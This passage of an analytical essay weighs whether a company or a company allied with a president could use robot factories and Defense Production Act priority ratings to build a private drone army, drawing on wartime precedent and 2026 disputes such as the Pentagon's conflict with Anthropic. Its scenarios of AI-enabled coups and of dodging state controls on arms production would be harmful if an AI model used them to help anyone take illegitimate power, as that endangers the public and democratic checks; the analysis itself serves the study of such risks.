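General-purpose robots might make the risk much smaller. Wright Aeronautical feared owning an engine plant without orders, because the plant could make little else. A factory with adaptable robots could switch products with new software and some new tools. If the robots worked well, they would also have an enormous civilian market. A company could then build most of its industrial base at a profit and leave the unprofitable part, the weapons, until last. In that case, which fits Davidson's open scenario, most of the investment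 would not need a state guarantee.

The robots of 2026 do not yet earn enough to show that this would work, but private investors are already risking money on it. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla's third-quarter operating profit fell by 56 percent year over year, while its capital spending rose by 110 percent. Tesla expects to invest about $20 billion in 2026, more than six times what it would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. Only part of this is for robots, and Optimus has no separate revenue yet. Tesla is investing without guaranteed buyers for the robots, which American manufacturers in 1940 were mostly unwilling to do.

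Building quickly increases the risk. Davidson and Hadshar note that if a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years but needs it to pay for itself in one, the yearly charge rises tenfold. For a $1 billion plant that makes 100,000 robots a year, that would raise the charge per robot from $1,000 to $10,000. A company could afford this if each robot sold for much more than it cost to make, but the group would earn nothing from drones it kept for itself.

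A state would also keep an advantage in raising money, because it can force people to consume less. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does so, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second (e^(1.6 − 0.8)). A government can raise reinvestment through taxes and rationing. A company's leaders can withhold dividends if they control enough votes, but they cannot make their customers or the rest of the country save. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers why authoritarian states in particular might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

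### Plants: building instead of taking

A group that could build new factories quickly would have less need for the power of requisition. According to Denain and Rivière, a company with unlimited money and demand could build a robot factory in China in 6 to 9 months, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars 8 months after construction began. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more, not much better than the wartime average of 31 months for a new American aircraft assembly plant.

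Companies in both places have access to much the same engineering knowledge, so this gap suggests that suppliers, experienced builders and permits matter a great deal. Robots might eventually replace the builders, but they could not grant themselves a building permit or a connection to the electricity grid.

In the West, therefore, a buyer in a hurry could save a year or more by converting an existing plant instead of building a new one. Denain and Rivière put a complete refit of an American assembly plant at 6 to 10 months, and Ford converted its large Louisville factory to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. But the buyer would need the owner to agree to sell. Tesla did not have this problem at Fremont, because it already owned the line and could choose to stop making cars there.

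One converted plant is also not enough, because Optimus has about 10,000 parts and, as 易 notes, output depends on the weakest supplier. Lambert reports that some of Tesla's suppliers could not maintain quality as volumes rose. A wartime government could convert an assembly plant and its suppliers at the same time, and tell each what to make. A private group would have to buy these firms, persuade them to cooperate or make the parts itself. AI could help the suppliers' engineers solve their quality problems, but only if the suppliers gave it access.

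Buyers might not gain the necessary knowledge either. Lee suggests that if all the employees of the world's chip factories disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories might take decades. Much of what the staff know, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from producing faulty chips, is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also learn by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

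Cotra's reply is more convincing for a company that has run its factories with AI for years than for one that has just bought an unfamiliar plant. A buyer who needed weapons within months would have to keep the existing staff, as American officials usually did when they seized a factory. The staff would have to be willing to make weapons for a private owner.

### Exclusive use and permission to make weapons

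A group could in theory have robots for every job, the best engineers and all the money it needed, and still have no right to stop other people from buying the supplies it needs. A company can keep rivals out of its own factories, but only a state can forbid other people's factories to supply them. This power would be most valuable in the first few years, when everyone was competing for machinery and gears, and less valuable once an automated economy had made them plentiful. A group that hoped to act before its government understood the danger would have to arm itself in those first few years.

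The group would also lack permission to make weapons. In the world wars, the government was the customer, so an arms manufacturer could advertise for workers and order explosives openly. A company that makes armed drones for its own use is breaking the law almost everywhere. AI could help the company hide the work, but a secret factory cannot easily grow very large. AI could also help it persuade officials to grant a licence, but the company would then depend on the state's permission.

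The last option is to build the weapons abroad. Binder argues that regulation could not stop automation everywhere, because the factories would move to places that allowed them, and those places would become rich. This argument is weaker for a private army. A government that welcomed robot factories for the tax revenue would have good reason to object when they began making weapons it did not control, because it would be the government closest to those weapons.

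## Powers lent to private firms and powers used against them

A government can forbid or allow a company to make weapons, and it can lend the company some of its own authority along with a contract. American officials do this every day, mostly for ordinary military supplies. A group can therefore use some of the state's command powers without controlling the state. Officials can also use their powers against a company, as they did against Anthropic in 2026.

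### The Defense Production Act in late 2026

The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), three of the 1950 law's titles remain. Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III lets him offer loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers several other matters, including agreements between competing firms to coordinate their work.

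The original Act also included powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict credit, but Congress let these expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president in 2026 therefore has far fewer powers over industry than Roosevelt had. He can still take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order, under a separate law on military conscription, but the steel seizure ruling of 1952 would make it hard for him to go beyond what Congress has authorised.

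The remaining parts of the Act are temporary, and Congress has renewed them more than 50 times. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. In September 2026 Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap funding law. By late November, Congress had still not passed full-year funding or another stopgap, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

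Some powers would survive another lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions are permanent. One protects a firm from damages if obeying an order under the Act makes it break a contract. The conscription law also authorizes some compulsory orders for military goods.

A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would narrow Title I. The president can now use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, but the bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The new condition might not restrict a determined president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

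### How a firm uses the government's priority

Today's priority ratings work much like those of 1941 but have only two levels. Most rated orders are marked DO and take precedence over all unrated orders. Orders for a few programmes the Pentagon considers most urgent are marked DX and take precedence over DO orders as well.

Suppose a missile manufacturer with a rated Army order needs 500 circuit boards by the end of January, but the board maker has already promised its January output to a carmaker. The missile manufacturer puts the rating on its order for the boards, and the carmaker has to wait if the board maker cannot fill both orders on time.

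The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings* requires a manufacturer to pass the rating on, using rated orders to buy what it needs to fill a rated order. *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a notice from the American chipmaker SkyWater Technology to its suppliers, lists the penalties. The Act keeps the wartime maximum for wilful violations, but the conscription law and related statutes allow a fine of up to $50,000 and three years in prison. The government can also ask a court to make a supplier stop all other work until it has completed its rated orders.

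A purchasing clerk at a missile company can therefore put a rating on an order, which the British government could not do when it bought American aircraft in 1940. But according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a firm may do this only if it has received a rated order itself or has official authorisation. It may not use a rating to buy more than it needs to fill the order it received, and it needs separate permission to use one for production machinery.

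Officials can relax some of these limits. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a firm ask to use ratings before it has a rated contract, if a suitable agency sponsors the request. The firm bears the loss if the contract never comes. Another part of the Code lets officials authorise ratings for items that the rules would not normally cover. These exceptions are sensible when a contractor has to order parts with long lead times, but a company with friendly officials in a suitable agency could use them to start exercising the state's priority before the state had bought anything.

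### Vaccines, respirators and ventilators

The Covid pandemic was the largest recent test of these powers outside the military. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 73 rated contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021, along with 60 projects and other actions to expand production. Officials used the ratings to speed delivery of more than 800 million N95 respirators, and American capacity to make them rose by over 50 million a month. In an earlier audit, GAO reported that manufacturers had delivered nearly all of the about 181,000 ventilators ordered under rated contracts.

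Vaccine manufacturers also received ratings. *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports 18 ratings for companies in Operation Warp Speed, the government's programme to develop and buy vaccines and treatments. A vaccine company could use its rating to get filters, chemicals and glass vials before other customers.

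American factories made hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but Bown (2022) notes that plants in the European Union and India soon overtook them. Shortages also persisted despite the ratings. FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* reports that manufacturers sometimes waited weeks for critical ingredients. A rating could give one vaccine company priority over another customer for an ingredient, but it could not increase the supply.

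Money probably contributed more than priority did. The government invested over $18 billion in developing and buying vaccines and treatments, and another $1.5 billion in contract factories. It spent much less on the suppliers of equipment and materials, which may help explain the waits. The episode is good evidence that private firms can use a state's priority quickly, but it only weakly supports the claim that this priority caused the surge.

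### Company executives in government

Governments have also given business executives a direct role in the decisions. Hundreds worked for the War Production Board and its predecessor for a dollar a year, or for nothing, while their companies kept paying their salaries. Many served in branches that drafted the orders for their own industries. They knew which factories could make what, and few career officials did.

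Senator Harry Truman's committee on the war programme attacked this arrangement in January 1942, arguing that the executives might favour their employers without intending to. Donald Nelson, the Board's head, replied that he could not do without them and that many could not afford to live on government pay. The Board barred them from decisions that directly affected their own companies, but a decision about a whole industry could affect those companies almost as much. In March Robert Guthrie, a senior official, resigned and accused some of the executives of delaying the conversion of civilian factories.

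None of these executives could use the Board's powers as he liked. Other officials reviewed the orders, the military was a powerful rival, and Truman's committee investigated complaints. This is a precedent for companies influencing command powers from inside the government, but not for a company controlling them.

Title VII of the Act still allows a reserve of industry executives whom the president can call into government service in an emergency. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology. They included Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. These advisers have much less power than the wartime executives, who decided which factories got metal.

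### Public support for the power supply

The second Trump administration has used the Act to support energy supply, which AI data centres need, though not specifically for them. Congress provided $1 billion for the Act in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports grants or plans of up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. In one finding, the president declared transformers and transmission lines essential to national defence.

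These sums are tiny for the AI industry, since the whole $1 billion is about 0.15 percent of the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A company that rich would gain far more from a priority rating than from a grant, because a rating could move it ahead of other customers for a gas turbine or transformer. But in the energy projects that Roll Call describes, officials used the Act's financial powers, not its ratings.

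The choice of projects matters more to the debate about concentrated power than their size. Several of the announcements came shortly before the November elections, in places where Republican candidates faced close races. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues from a free-market position that presidents of both parties have subsidised industries they favour under an ever-wider definition of national defence. If a president can classify a gas pipeline as a defence need, he could do the same for a friendly company's robot factory.

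### A company allied with a president

In one of Davidson's scenarios, a company works with a president and so avoids much of the difficulty of arming in secret. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that people could combine his three routes to power. In this scenario, an elected leader who wants to escape the limits on his office would ally with a company that can build its own armed force. Forethought lists heads of state, along with military officials and the leaders of AI projects, among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI.

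The president already commands an army, but he might need the company's weapons because soldiers and officials may refuse an illegal order, and the company could build machines that would obey it. In return, the company would gain government contracts, permission to make weapons and protection from the authorities. Each would also have reason to fear the other, since a company with its own drone army could turn on the president.

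A president can give some of this protection by declining to enforce a law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the pause several times. The department assured companies such as Apple and Google that they would not face penalties for carrying the app. Neither Congress nor the courts ended the pause, which lasted about a year.

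A private army would alarm far more people than a video app. Every American state also restricts private armed groups in some way, and can enforce its own laws without relying on federal prosecutors. A presidential pardon covers only federal crimes, and a later administration could prosecute anyone the president had not pardoned. But these threats deter people much less if they expect the takeover to succeed.

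The table shows how far a friendly administration could share each of the four powers under current law. The entries are judgements, and an administration willing to ignore the courts could go further.

| Power | What it could provide | What it would struggle to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Ratings for government orders, sometimes in advance | Ratings for weapons that the company openly kept for itself |
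| Labour | Government jobs and contracts that attract workers | Authority to direct civilians or stop them from leaving |
| Finance | Large contracts, loans and purchase commitments | Money that Congress has not approved |
| Plants | New factories or the use of government-owned ones | A general power to take over competitors' factories |

The company might not need much from the right-hand column. Suppose the government orders 50,000 drones for the Army, and the company builds a line that makes 1,000 a week. The ratings secure its motors, and the contract pays for the machinery. After filling the order in 50 weeks, the company still has the factory, the staff and the suppliers. It can make another 10,000 drones in ten weeks unless someone stops it.

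If the government kept ownership of the factory, as it usually did in the Second World War, later officials would have more control over what was made there. This would help little if the president himself wanted the company to misuse the factory.

The argument from wartime production is therefore weakest when applied to this alliance. The company could use the government's priority ratings and public money before any seizure of power, so it would not need better technology to replace them. Its suppliers would cooperate because they would think they were serving the government. Whether the plan worked would depend mainly on Congress, the courts, state governments and the armed forces.

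Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. Rules that require several institutions to agree are more useful here than rules that the president can change alone.

### How a government can stop a company

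A government that opposed the group could intervene in many ways, few of which would require emergency powers. American manufacturers of military equipment must register with the State Department even if they do not export it. Makers of explosives and machine guns need federal licences, which allow inspectors to check their premises and records. Police with a warrant can search a factory and seize illegal weapons. The government can also block exports and imports, stop buying from a company, and tell other contractors to do the same.

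The government can use the Act to find out what companies are doing. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs, safety tests and protections against model theft. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These reports would not have revealed what a robot factory was making, but officials could use similar powers to ask industrial companies about their production.

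Priority ratings would also let the government take supplies from the group without outbidding it. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 robot gears a month, and a company has ordered 4,000 at twice the usual price. If the government places rated orders for all 10,000, the factory must fill those first, however much the company offers. The government would need a defence use for the gears, but if it feared an armed uprising, it would probably be expanding its own production anyway and could use the gears for that.

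That expansion might be slow. Trump invoked the Act for munitions on 11 June 2026, after a war with Iran had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In the memorandum, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that there might be "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Act requires this finding before the government can organise voluntary agreements among firms, so the invocation is more a request for cooperation than an order.

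Money is another constraint. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for the 2027 financial year, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. That was more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion Congress had appropriated for it since 2020. But the stopgap law of September barred the Pentagon from starting new production or raising output above the 2026 rate, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An incumbent state may need Congress to agree before it can use its enormous resources. Wartime governments rarely waited long for money, but a group that acted in peacetime might gain some time from such delays.

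### Export controls and informal licensing

The fastest intervention against an AI company came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. It restored the withdrawn models on 1 July.

Earlier that month, an executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government had in practice created a licensing system without a law openly establishing one.

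Officials could evidently act within days against a leading company, using a law that Congress had written for another purpose. The case also suggests that a government can object to a product as soon as it considers it dangerous, without waiting for the company to break the law. This is reassuring if the worry is that officials could do nothing while a company armed itself.

But a model is much easier to withdraw than an arsenal. Anthropic had announced its models publicly and could stop serving them from its own computers. If officials learned that someone had built 10,000 drones, they would have to find and secure every one, possibly against resistance. The government also already knew what it wanted to stop, so the case doesn't show that it would notice a factory whose owner claimed to be making industrial robots. Officials with access to new models before release might learn that an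 AI could design weapons, but they wouldn't learn that somebody was building them.

The Information also reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the system worked. Secrecy may protect sensitive test results, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the government treats rival companies equally.

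### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act came up in a different dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, and had also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, because the first treated Claude as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger.

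It is uncertain whether the Act would have worked. A rated order can make a company sell its normal product to the government first, but the rules let a firm reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude without those limits was a different product. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

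Such a designation can bar military contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

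The government acted about seven months before the appeals court ruled. That gap would help if a company really were preparing an uprising, because officials could cut the company off first and defend the decision later. But it is dangerous when officials are wrong or want to punish a critic.

The designation also did not cripple Anthropic, which kept its other customers and went ahead with its record share sale in November. Losing government business would badly hurt an ordinary arms manufacturer, but a company with a large civilian market could continue to grow. To stop such a company from making weapons, the government would need to do more than refuse to buy from it.

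Neither case concerned weapons production, and in the Pentagon dispute the company asked for limits on the use of its technology. We therefore can't infer much from the government's willingness to act about how it would treat a company that offered it autonomous weapons without conditions. It might welcome such a company as a supplier and only later discover how dependent it had become.

A president allied with one AI company could also use these powers against its competitors. Officials could delay a rival's new model, exclude its products from military work or give the ally's orders higher priority. Each step might look like an ordinary decision about security or procurement, and the rival could spend months in court while the ally expanded.
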